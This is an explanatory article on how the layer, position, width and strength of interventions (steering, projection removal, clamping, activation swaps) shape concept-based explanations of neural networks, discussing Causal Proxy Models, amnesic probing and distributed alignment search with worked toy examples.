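# How the site and size of an intervention affect concept-based explanations of neural networks

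## What does it mean to intervene on a concept inside a network?

Concept-based explanations account for a neural network's behaviour in terms of properties that people can name, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review or the stripes on an animal in a photograph. The network itself contains only unlabelled numbers, which the explanation has to connect to those properties. In one family of methods, researchers do this by changing the network's internal representation of a concept while the network runs, leaving everything else alone as far as they can, and recording how the output changes. If they weaken the network's representation of "good service" and the star rating it predicts for a review falls, they have some evidence that the rating depends on service.

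They could also rewrite the review so that the waiter is rude, though someone has to write the new version and keep everything else the same. Or they could train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's internal numbers. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that a probe can find information that has no effect on what the network does, so a causal claim probably needs some kind of intervention. Researchers then have to decide where in the network to intervene and how large a change to make, and the answer can depend heavily on both.

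### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A neural network transforms its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for a given input. Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for each token at each layer. Identifying a particular activation therefore requires both a layer and a token position. In an image network, the position is a location in the image.

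*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of what happens between layers. Each token starts as a vector called its embedding. Every layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, and h is its value at one layer and one token. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Inside a layer, attention heads move information between tokens' vectors, while the other main component, the MLP, works on one token at a time.

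Because of this arrangement, a change to h after layer 10 can affect only layer 11 and beyond, and it persists unless a later layer cancels it. A change at one token can affect other tokens only through later attention heads. It is also not obvious from the text which tokens carry a concept. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that small language models gather the sentiment of a phrase onto commas, full stops and nouns that have no sentiment of their own.

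### Why researchers treat a concept as a direction

Looking at the dimensions of h one by one rarely helps. As Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that interact with it, and get exactly the same model behaviour, so single coordinates have no special status. Researchers look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a formal version:

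h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Here b is a constant vector, each vⱼ is a direction of length 1 that is nearly perpendicular to the others, and aⱼ is the amount of that direction in this activation. We read aⱼ by taking the dot product of h − b with vⱼ, and change it by adding or subtracting a multiple of vⱼ. Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, this should barely change the other concepts.

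*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong version. The weak version has plenty of support, but each result applies only to the setting tested. Linear probes trained to find black and white stones inside a network trained on the board game Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99% at one layer of the same kind of network. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. An experimenter who steers along a direction at layer 12 is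 therefore assuming that the concept is a direction at that layer, and evidence from layer 20 does not settle whether it is.

The commonest way to find the direction is the difference of means:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

One runs the network on examples with the concept and averages the activations at the chosen site to get μ₊, then does the same for examples without the concept to get μ₋. The difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, cancels out whatever the two sets share. The main alternative, the concept activation vector, comes from a classifier. The two approaches can agree closely. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues got a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the difference of means for sentiment and the direction from a logistic regression (1 would mean the same direction).

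A concept's vector depends on which "examples without the concept" are used to compute it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, distinguish a contrastive set, which expresses the opposite concept, from a random set, which merely lacks the concept. For example, subtracting sadness from joy gives a different vector from subtracting everything else from joy.

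### Four operations

Let u = v/‖v‖ be the concept vector v divided by its length ‖v‖, so that u has length 1. Then u·h is the amount of h that lies along the concept direction. The table shows four ways to change this amount for a toy activation h = (3, 4) and v = (2, 0), which gives u = (1, 0).

| Operation | Formula | Result for h = (3, 4) | What decides how far h moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | h ← h + αv | (7, 4) with α = 2 | The chosen α, whatever the input |
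| Removing | h ← h − (u·h)u | (0, 4) | The amount already present |
| Clamping | h ← h + (k − u·h)u | (5, 4) with k = 5 | The distance to the target k |
| Swapping | h ← h + (u·hₛ − u·h)u | (−1, 4) with hₛ = (−1, 6) | The gap between two inputs |

Steering usually means adding a concept vector, scaled by a coefficient α, to an activation. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. The push is the same however much of the concept the activation already contains.

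Removing by projection deletes the activation's component along u and leaves the rest. The removal can also be partial. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) multiplies the deleted component by a number between 0 and 1, and removes random directions for comparison. In that experiment, the changed activation goes straight to the output step without re-running the transformer's internal computations, so the result doesn't reflect how later layers would have processed the change.

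Clamping sets the component to a fixed value k, and removing it is the special case k = 0. In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as weighted sums of many directions, with only a few in use at a time. One direction in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum observed value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

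Whether clamping is better than adding seems to depend on the task. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) compared the two in text-to-speech models, using the same direction and nominal intensity. When they steered one model toward very slow speech by adding, 92% of the recordings never ended. With clamping, all of them ended, and the speech slowed from 3.5 to 2.1 words per second. Their explanation is that each generated sound becomes part of the input for the next, so the effect of adding a constant accumulates, whereas clamping stops changing the activation once it reaches the target. For language models, however, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) considers both operations and recommends adding, because it is simpler and takes less computation.

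Swapping takes the value from another input. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching when they run it over many components to find the ones that matter. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and sees how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the swap tests only the difference in landmark. The formula in the table swaps one direction, while swapping the whole activation is h ← hₛ, which gives (−1, 6) in the toy case.

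*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) stresses that neither full removal nor swapping has a strength setting, since removal deletes exactly what is there and swapping installs exactly what the network computed elsewhere. A swapped value is therefore always one that some real input produces, while a value set to ten times a maximum is not guaranteed to be. However, no input may produce the swapped component together with the rest of h.

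### The effect, and the choices behind it

The effect of an intervention is the output with the intervention minus the output without it. If the probability of the word "terrible" is 0.10 without the intervention and 0.35 with it, the effect is +0.25. Taimeskhanov and colleagues define it this way for steering, and *In-Context Algebra* (2025) uses the same subtraction for swaps.

When a model generates text by random sampling, two runs can differ even without an intervention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids these chance differences by always taking the model's most probable next token, and uses a run without the intervention (α = 0) as its baseline.

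Every such experiment fixes the layer, position, width, strength, data and output measure. For example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They built vectors for 171 emotion words from short stories the model had written, subtracting the average over all the emotions. Then they showed the model pairs of activities from a set of 64 and asked it to choose one from each pair.

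- **Layer:** a band of middle layers.
- **Position:** the tokens naming the activity, and no others.
- **Width:** one direction at a time.
- **Strength:** 0.5, relative to the average length of activations at that layer.
- **Data:** the stories for building the vectors, and the pairs of activities for testing them.
- **Output measure:** the change in an activity's Elo score, a rating computed from wins and losses as in chess.

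The vector for "blissful" raised the score of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the vector for "hostile" lowered it by 303.

Steering methods differ in where they intervene. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises common methods, describing Activation Addition as adding a vector at one token position, Contrastive Activation Addition as adding one at every position during generation, and Inference-Time Intervention as working on attention heads instead of the residual stream. Some methods choose the site after computing candidate vectors. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes computing a difference of means for each layer and token position, then picking one of the candidates.

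The measured effect of an intervention also depends on the data and the output measure. When Tigges and colleagues swapped sentiment along their difference-of-means direction in the model Pythia-1.4b, they flipped 82% of predictions on simple template reviews and 17% on real film reviews. The effect was 74% on the template reviews and 28% on the film reviews when measured by the shift in the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. Each figure is the best result over all layers.

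### Two meanings of "size"

People speak of a "large" intervention in two unrelated senses. Width is the number of dimensions or directions that the intervention changes. Strength is how far it moves the activation. Adding one vector has width 1 at any α. Swapping an entire activation of 4,096 dimensions has width 4,096, and may still move h only slightly if the two inputs are alike. For swaps, one formula covers the whole range of widths. Let U be a matrix whose columns are m perpendicular directions of length 1; then

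h ← h + UUᵀ(hₛ − h)

swaps those m directions and leaves the others alone. With m = 1 it is the swap in the table, and with m equal to the number of dimensions it replaces h completely.

Strength has a complication of its own, because α is not a distance. The distance is α‖v‖, and what it amounts to depends on the length of the activation. Hence the relative strength:

c = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Suppose ‖v‖ = 5 and α = 4, so the added vector has length 20. That is 20% of the activation's length at a site where the activation has length 100, but 5% at a site where it has length 400. The same α therefore makes a much larger relative change at the first site.

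The length of real activations can vary this much within a single run. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that activations in a Qwen model have an average length of 1,577 at prompt tokens and about 840 at generated tokens. An added vector of length 1,000 is therefore about 63% of the average length at prompt tokens and 119% at generated tokens. Relative size also varies between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured ‖v‖/‖h‖ across the Qwen3 family and found values from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clean relation to model size. The data used to build v matter too. When Verdini and colleagues built their speed direction from naturally fast and slow speech instead of artificially stretched recordings, the gap between the two averages was six times smaller, and they needed three to six times the coefficient to reach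 a given speed.

Relative strength removes much of this trouble if authors state which length they divide by. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) divides by the length of each activation at the moment of steering, so every token moves by the same fraction of its activation's length. Sofroniew and colleagues divide by an average length over a large dataset, so every token moves the same distance, but the fraction varies. The notation can also cause confusion, since the covariance paper uses α for relative strength and the steering-grids paper uses c for raw strength. Even at the same strength, interventions can have different effects, because the result also depends on the activation's other contents and on what the later layers compute from it.

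### One point on a surface

Even with the data and the output measure held fixed, the effect of an intervention still depends on its layer, position, width and strength. A paper that reports a single effect has measured it for only one combination of these choices. Wu and colleagues, considering only layer and strength, call such a number "a point on two hidden axes". Another combination can support a different explanation. In the speech models, Verdini and colleagues could read speaking rate from nearly every layer, but clamping it in the early layers changed almost nothing, while clamping it around the middle changed the speed a great deal. Someone who had tested only an early layer could reasonably have reported that the model doesn't use that direction. Comparisons between concepts can change too. If "food" has the larger effect on a predicted rating at layer 4 and "service" has the larger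 effect at layer 9, then which concept appears to matter more to the classifier depends on which layer the researcher tested.

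## How do the layer and width of the site change an explanation of a sentiment classifier?

In an early controlled test on restaurant reviews, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained networks called Causal Proxy Models to explain sentiment classifiers by swapping part of an activation. They varied the layer and width of the swap. The classifiers were three small transformers with 12 layers each (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and a small LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. People had rewritten many of the reviews to change a single concept, so the researchers could check each explanation against the classifier's actual output on the rewritten text.

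### Reviews that differ in one concept

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, started from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to change the evaluation of the food, service, ambiance or noise in a review and leave everything else alone. Each concept can be positive, negative or unknown (not mentioned in the review). The dataset has 15,089 texts, and five workers rated each one from one to five stars. In a toy example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two, and making the waiter friendly raises it to five.

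For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the concept matched the goal. There is still some noise, because the same change, such as making a waiter rude, can be written in many ways. In 176 cases, two edits had the same original and the same goal, and most of these pairs were within one star of each other.

Let N be the classifier, x a review and x̃ its rewritten version. The effect of the concept on this review is

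effect = N(x̃) − N(x)

where N(x) is a vector of five scores, one for each star rating. When Abraham and colleagues collapsed these scores to the most probable rating, changing the food from negative to positive raised BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars on average. The same change raised it by 1.42 stars for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise.

An explanation method has to estimate the effect without using x̃. Its error is the distance between the estimated and the real effect, averaged over many pairs of reviews. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The table shows each one for a toy two-class classifier, where the real effect is (0.3, −0.3).

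| Distance | What it compares | Estimate (0.6, −0.6) | Estimate (−0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Direction and size together | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Cosine | Direction only | 0 | 2 |
| Norm difference | Size only | 0.42 | 0 |

The second estimate points in exactly the opposite direction and still gets a perfect norm difference, so the norm difference means little by itself. For BERT, an explainer that guesses at random has errors of 0.94 (L2), 1.00 (cosine) and 0.67 (norm difference). An adapted version of TCAV, which measures how sensitive each output score is to a small move along a concept activation vector, had errors of 0.82, 1.00 and 0.78, so it was no better than guessing on direction and worse on size.

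### Training a slice to carry a concept

Causal Proxy Models build on interchange intervention training. Researchers ordinarily use swaps to test a finished network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a successful swap as evidence that the network localizes a variable at the swapped site. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead change the network's weights until the swap works.

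Their smallest example is a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two internal numbers:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose we want h₁ to stand for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. We run the network on (0, 1), where h₂ = 0.50, and replace h₁ with its value from (1, 0), which is 0.45. Both variables should now be true, but the sum is only 0.95, so the network outputs false. It fails 6 of the 32 swaps in this way. After one training update on one failed swap, it passes all 32 and still gives the same answers to ordinary inputs. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every input and still differ in whether a swap works.

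Wu and colleagues apply this to reviews. They copy the classifier N to make a proxy P, freeze N, and reserve a slice of one activation in P for each of the four concepts. A slice is just a block of neighbouring dimensions. One training step for service goes like this:

1. Take a review x with bad service and a version x̃ with good service. Run N on x̃ and keep the output as the target.
2. Pick any training review s with good service. Run P on s and save its service slice.
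3. Run P on x, overwrite its service slice with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Adjust the weights of P to bring this output closer to the target.

The review s can be about a different restaurant with terrible food. P gets information about the changed service only from the swapped slice, so it can reduce its error only by storing information about service there. Training also favors keeping information about food out of that slice, since the food in s is irrelevant to the target.

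The full training loss has three parts:

loss = CE(N(x), P(x)) + 3 · CE(N(x̃), P_swap(x)) + CE(concept label, probe(slice))

CE is cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between a prediction and its target. The first term keeps P's ordinary predictions close to N's, and the second is the swap objective. The third trains a small probe to read the concept's label from the concept's slice, and trains P to make the label readable there. After training, the estimated effect for a new review is P_swap(x) − N(x), which can be computed without rewriting the review.

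The rewritten reviews gave 19,684 training pairs. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers made 74,574 pairs by matching existing reviews whose labels differ in only one concept.

### The best layers and widths

The transformer experiments covered layers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and slices of 1, 16, 64, 128 and 192 dimensions per concept. The LSTM produces a single vector for the whole review, so only the width could vary, and its experiments covered widths of 1, 16, 64 and 75. Each version was trained with three seeds.

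| Network | Best layer | Best width per concept | Dimensions in all four slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10 | 192 | 768 of 768 |
| RoBERTa | 8 | 192 | 768 of 768 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 192 | 768 of 768 |
| LSTM | n/a | 64 | 256 of 300 |

The layer made a large difference. Deeper layers tended to do better, but in BERT and RoBERTa the last layer was slightly worse than some earlier ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the layers after the swap help the network process the new information. That may be right for BERT and RoBERTa, but GPT-2 did best at layer 12, which has no layers after it. The token position also differs, with the swap at the first token in BERT and RoBERTa and at the final token in GPT-2, where each token can receive information only from the tokens before it.

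Geiger and colleagues had already found that the best depth depends on the task and the network, even when training can move the information around. They trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences and tried placing one intermediate variable at different layers. Accuracy was lower at the first few layers and nearly perfect from layer 6 onward. In an image network that had to find a digit in a grid of four, layers close to the output didn't work at all.

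Wider slices helped all three transformers, with smaller gains at each step. Four equal slices can be at most 192 wide, because they then fill the whole 768-dimensional vector, so the experiment could not test whether still wider slices would do worse. In the LSTM, slices of 75 fill the vector, but slices of 64 did better, perhaps because they leave 44 dimensions for information outside the four concepts, such as the price. GPT-2 has no spare dimensions at its best site, and no later layer that could draw information from other tokens. Everything that affects its prediction must therefore be in the four slices, and swapping the food slice may also swap some information that isn't about food.

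An experiment on BERT gives some evidence of this kind of spillover. Swapping in slices from reviews that don't mention food was meant to remove food's influence. The correlation between the food label and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other concepts changed too. The experiment used only one width, so it's unclear how much of the spillover comes from the width. A later section covers whether wide swaps help in networks without this training.

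The sweep also doesn't show whether food matters more at one layer and service at another, the case raised at the end of the previous section, because its errors are averaged over all four concepts. The concepts are weighted by their share of the pairs in CEBaB, which is about 36% for food and 17% for noise. Layer 10 might be best for food and mediocre for noise, and the average would hardly show it.

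### How accurate the explanations are

The table gives the errors on the test reviews for methods that had access to human rewrites, next to the best result from any earlier method. The last column includes the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Network | Distance | Best earlier method | GPT-3 rewrites | Proxy with input token | Proxy with swapped slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | L2 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 (±0.03) |
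| | Cosine | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 (±0.04) |
| | Norm difference | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 (±0.01) |
| RoBERTa | L2 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 (±0.03) |
| | Cosine | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 (±0.03) |
| | Norm difference | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 (±0.05) |
| GPT-2 | L2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 (±0.04) |
| | Cosine | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 (±0.05) |
| | Norm difference | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.27 (±0.05) |
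| LSTM | L2 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 (±0.01) |
| | Cosine | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 (±0.00) |
| | Norm difference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 (±0.00) |

Swapping the slice clearly outperforms the earlier methods, but those methods had no rewritten reviews to learn from. Its advantage shrinks when it learns from the cheaper matched pairs instead of rewritten reviews. BERT's L2 error rises from 0.45 to 0.60, and RoBERTa's norm difference of 0.45 only equals the best earlier result.

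The proxy in the "input token" column has no intervention site. It gets the original review plus an extra token that means, for example, "service becomes positive", and learns to predict what the classifier would do. It matches or beats the swapped slice in all twelve rows. The GPT-3 method has no site in the classifier either, because a language model writes the changed review and the classifier reads it. One can therefore predict the effects of a concept well without knowing where any network represents it, so a low error isn't evidence that a concept has a particular location.

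The cosine errors also need a stricter baseline than the 1.00 that random guessing gets. Wu and colleagues tested a proxy with random weights, which was useless as a classifier, and its cosine error for BERT was 0.52, lower than the 0.59 of the best earlier method. This is probably because the formula P_swap(x) − N(x) contains the classifier's real output for x. If N is confident that a review deserves five stars, subtracting N(x) from almost any output gives a vector that points away from five stars, and most edits of that review would also move the rating in that direction. The trained proxy's 0.36 improves on 0.52, but by less than the comparison with 1.00 suggests.

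### Where a concept can be stored

The researchers then removed parts of the training, keeping the same sites. Each cell gives the L2 error and then the cosine error.

| Network | Full training | Without the label probe | Without the swap objective | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.86 |
| RoBERTa | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.93 |
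| GPT-2 | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| LSTM | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.74 |

Almost all of the improvement in L2 comes from the swap objective. Without it, the proxy learns to make each concept's label readable from its slice, but the swaps still fail. This directly demonstrates the previous section's point about probes.

The last column shows the unmodified classifier. For BERT, its L2 error is 0.80 and its norm difference is 0.76. An explainer that always predicts "no effect" would get the same value on both distances, equal to the average size of the real effects. The two BERT values are close, which suggests that swapping a slice in the unmodified classifier hardly changes its output.

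BERT may still represent service at layer 10. The slices are arbitrary blocks of dimensions, and before training there is no reason for service to occupy one block and food another, so each block probably contains some information about every concept. A swap along a direction estimated from the data might work much better at the same layer. The untrained comparison also covers only the site that was best after training.

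The sweep therefore measures how well training can install a concept at each site. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, likewise describes the method as inducing a causal structure at a layer the user chooses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different assignments of concepts to parts of a network can give different results. Finding where the original classifier keeps "service" would require running the sweep on the frozen classifier, with directions fitted at each layer. Even a successful swap wouldn't settle where the classifier keeps the concept, because interventions at other locations may work equally well, as *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) points out.

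Wu and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by using the proxy instead of the classifier. The proxy's ordinary predictions are about as accurate, and it explains its own behaviour better than the classifier's, with the L2 error for GPT-2 falling from 0.41 to 0.36 when the proxy's own behaviour is the target. A statement about the service slice at layer 10 would then be about the network that people are using.

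They also checked whether the trained slices contain the right concepts, using a review that mentions loud music, tasteless decorations, friendly waiters and delicious pasta. They computed how much each word contributed to a positive prediction through each slice alone. In a proxy trained without the label probe, "loud" counted most strongly against a positive prediction through the noise slice. "Friendly" and "waiter" counted most strongly in favour through the service slice, though "delicious" wrongly counted in favour there too. The untouched classifier showed no such pattern.

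The totals for each concept were unstable, which makes this result less encouraging. In the BERT proxy with all three training terms, the total for food was +1.54 after two rounds of training, +0.62 after six, and −0.88 in the version the researchers selected. All three versions rated the review as neutral and had the same layer and width. This is only one review, but someone explaining its rating would have reported that the food helped or hurt, depending on when training stopped.

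### Choosing the site on the test reviews

Wu and colleagues plot the errors from their sweep on the test set, and they use the best layer and width for the paper's other results. They therefore chose the site using the same test reviews as in the main error table. This makes the reported errors somewhat too low, since the lowest of several noisy scores is partly due to chance.

The L2 error for BERT has a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, so an average over three seeds has a standard deviation of about 0.03/√3 ≈ 0.017. If all six layers were equally good, choosing the one with the lowest average would understate the true error by roughly 0.02 on average. Choosing the width the same way would add a little to this bias, while real differences between the layers would reduce it.

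A bias of 0.02 or 0.03 is too small to explain the improvement over earlier methods, which is 0.29 for BERT, but it is as large as most of the gaps between the swapped slice and the input token. The input-token proxy has no site to choose, so correcting the bias would probably put the swapped slice slightly further behind. The researchers could have avoided the bias by choosing the site on the separate development set of 1,673 reviews that they already used to decide when to stop training.

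The choice of layer is less certain than the improvement over earlier methods. Three seeds per layer are enough to tell a bad layer from a good one, but may not be enough to tell layer 10 from layer 8. The section on uncertainty explains which conclusions three seeds can support.

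## How many dimensions or concepts should an intervention change?

Ideally, an intervention changes just enough dimensions to change the whole concept. In Causal Proxy Models, the researchers could choose that number because they reserved a block of dimensions for each concept and trained the model to put the concept there. Ordinary training puts a concept in whichever dimensions help the model's performance, so the experimenter has to work out how many it occupies.

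Suppose a classifier's score is h₁ + h₂ + h₃, where h₁ and h₂ both encode service quality and h₃ encodes food quality. A review with bad service and good food gives (−1, −1, 2), and one with good service and bad food gives (1, 1, −2). Improving only the service in the first review should give (1, 1, 2) and raise its score from 0 to 4. The table shows what happens when we swap values from the second review into the first.

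| Dimensions swapped | Result | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, −1, 2) | +2 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (1, 1, 2) | +4 |
| All three | (1, 1, −2) | 0 |

The narrowest swap captures half of the effect. The widest swap also transfers the bad food, which cancels the effect of the good service, so an experimenter who tried only that width might conclude that service doesn't matter. In a real network, the correct answer is unknown and the concepts don't align with the coordinates, so researchers need another way to tell whether a site is too narrow or too wide.

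### Removing a concept, and removing random directions

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words by removing that information from its activations and checking whether the predictions got worse. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from the activations, removed the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until the last classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of that achieved by always guessing the most common label.

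Each round removes one direction per label, so the total grows quickly. Removing information about 12 coarse parts of speech meant deleting 264 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, and removing information about 41 grammatical roles (subject, object and so on) meant deleting 738. Deleting that many directions would damage almost any prediction, whatever they contained. So Elazar and colleagues ran a control that removes the same number of random directions, and attributed to the property only the damage beyond what the control caused.

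For coarse parts of speech, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% for the control, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information. (Accuracy started so high because BERT could see the word it was predicting.) For grammatical roles, accuracy fell to 7.1%, but the control fell to 12.3%, so nearly all of the drop came from the number of dimensions changed. When the researchers hid the words, both figures were 4.7%, so the comparison could no longer distinguish the intervention's effect from the control's.

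A second control gives the correct labels back to the network as extra input and retrains the output step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label information can explain the earlier drop. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, which suggests that the intervention had also removed other information. The test is somewhat lenient because retraining itself adds three or four points.

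Narrower removal methods give a much clearer result. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two of them. Mean projection takes the average activation for each label, subtracts the average for all the other labels, and removes the resulting directions. LEACE is a related method that provably removes all the information a linear classifier could use. Both need to remove at most one direction per label. For a concept with two labels, such as positive and negative, they need to remove only one direction in total, because the two differences of means lie on the same line.

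| Property | Method | Directions | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | Iterative | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | Iterative | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | Iterative | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
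| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

The iterative method fails the control on two of the three properties, where random directions did more damage than the chosen ones. The narrow methods pass on all three and erase the property nearly as well as the iterative method. After mean projection, a new classifier could recover the grammatical role 14.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common role.

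The choice of method also changes which property looks most important. With iterative removal, removing grammatical roles lowers accuracy the most (85 points, against 80 for fine parts of speech). With mean projection, the drops are 15 points for grammatical roles and 29 for fine parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues declined to rank their properties because each removal took out a different number of dimensions, and this reversal suggests they were right. They also plotted accuracy after every round of removal, next to the same curve for random directions. Showing the effect at each step seems more useful than reporting only the endpoint.

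### Learning which directions to swap

Removing a concept can show that a network uses it, but not how. To test how, researchers write a small algorithm that the network might follow and look for the part of the activation that holds one of the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a test in which researchers change the variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding swap in the network, and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the outputs agree.

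Distributed alignment search finds the directions by gradient descent. It rotates the activation, replaces the first m rotated dimensions with those from another input, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation until the output matches the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter still has to choose m, and trying every value for an activation with thousands of dimensions would take too long.

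Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the width something the search can learn. For a single variable, the amount of rotated dimension k that gets swapped is roughly

weight = sigmoid((b − k)/β)

where b is the learned width and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If b = 100 and β = 10, dimension 90 has a weight of 0.73 and dimension 110 has a weight of 0.27, so a small change in b changes the result smoothly and gradient descent can adjust it. Shrinking β during training sharpens the boundary, until the search swaps each dimension completely or not at all.

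They applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they told to say yes only if a price fell between two amounts. An algorithm that checks whether the price is above the lower amount reached an interchange accuracy of 0.90. One that computes the midpoint of the range reached only 0.70, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation. The successful searches used 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions. That's an upper limit on what the variable needs. A yes-or-no variable could in principle fit along one direction.

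A search this flexible can also find structure that isn't there. The same team ran it on a model of the same design with random weights, which couldn't do the task, and got interchange accuracies of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. The directions scored 0% both on changed prompts and in a second random model. In Alpaca, by contrast, directions learned for one price range scored 0.95 on another.

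Rotations are a fairly restricted kind of map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that without this restriction, under mild assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a powerful enough map can identify the input from its activation and compute the algorithm itself. In the paper's experiments, such maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. A high score therefore means little unless we also know how flexible the map was and whether it works on new inputs.

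Within those limits, learned directions seem to be better sites than the alternatives. When Mueller and colleagues (2025) compared ways of locating causal variables in their benchmark *MIB*, distributed alignment search did best, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons.

### A narrow swap can work for the wrong reason

A swap of width one is not always safe, even though it changes so little. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small counterexample. Their network takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries x from input to output.

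Now run the network on x = 1, and swap in the value from x = 5 along the direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃ at all:

1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so their components along u are 1/√2 and 5/√2.
2. The swap adds the difference, 4/√2, times u, which is (2, 2, 0).
3. The new activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

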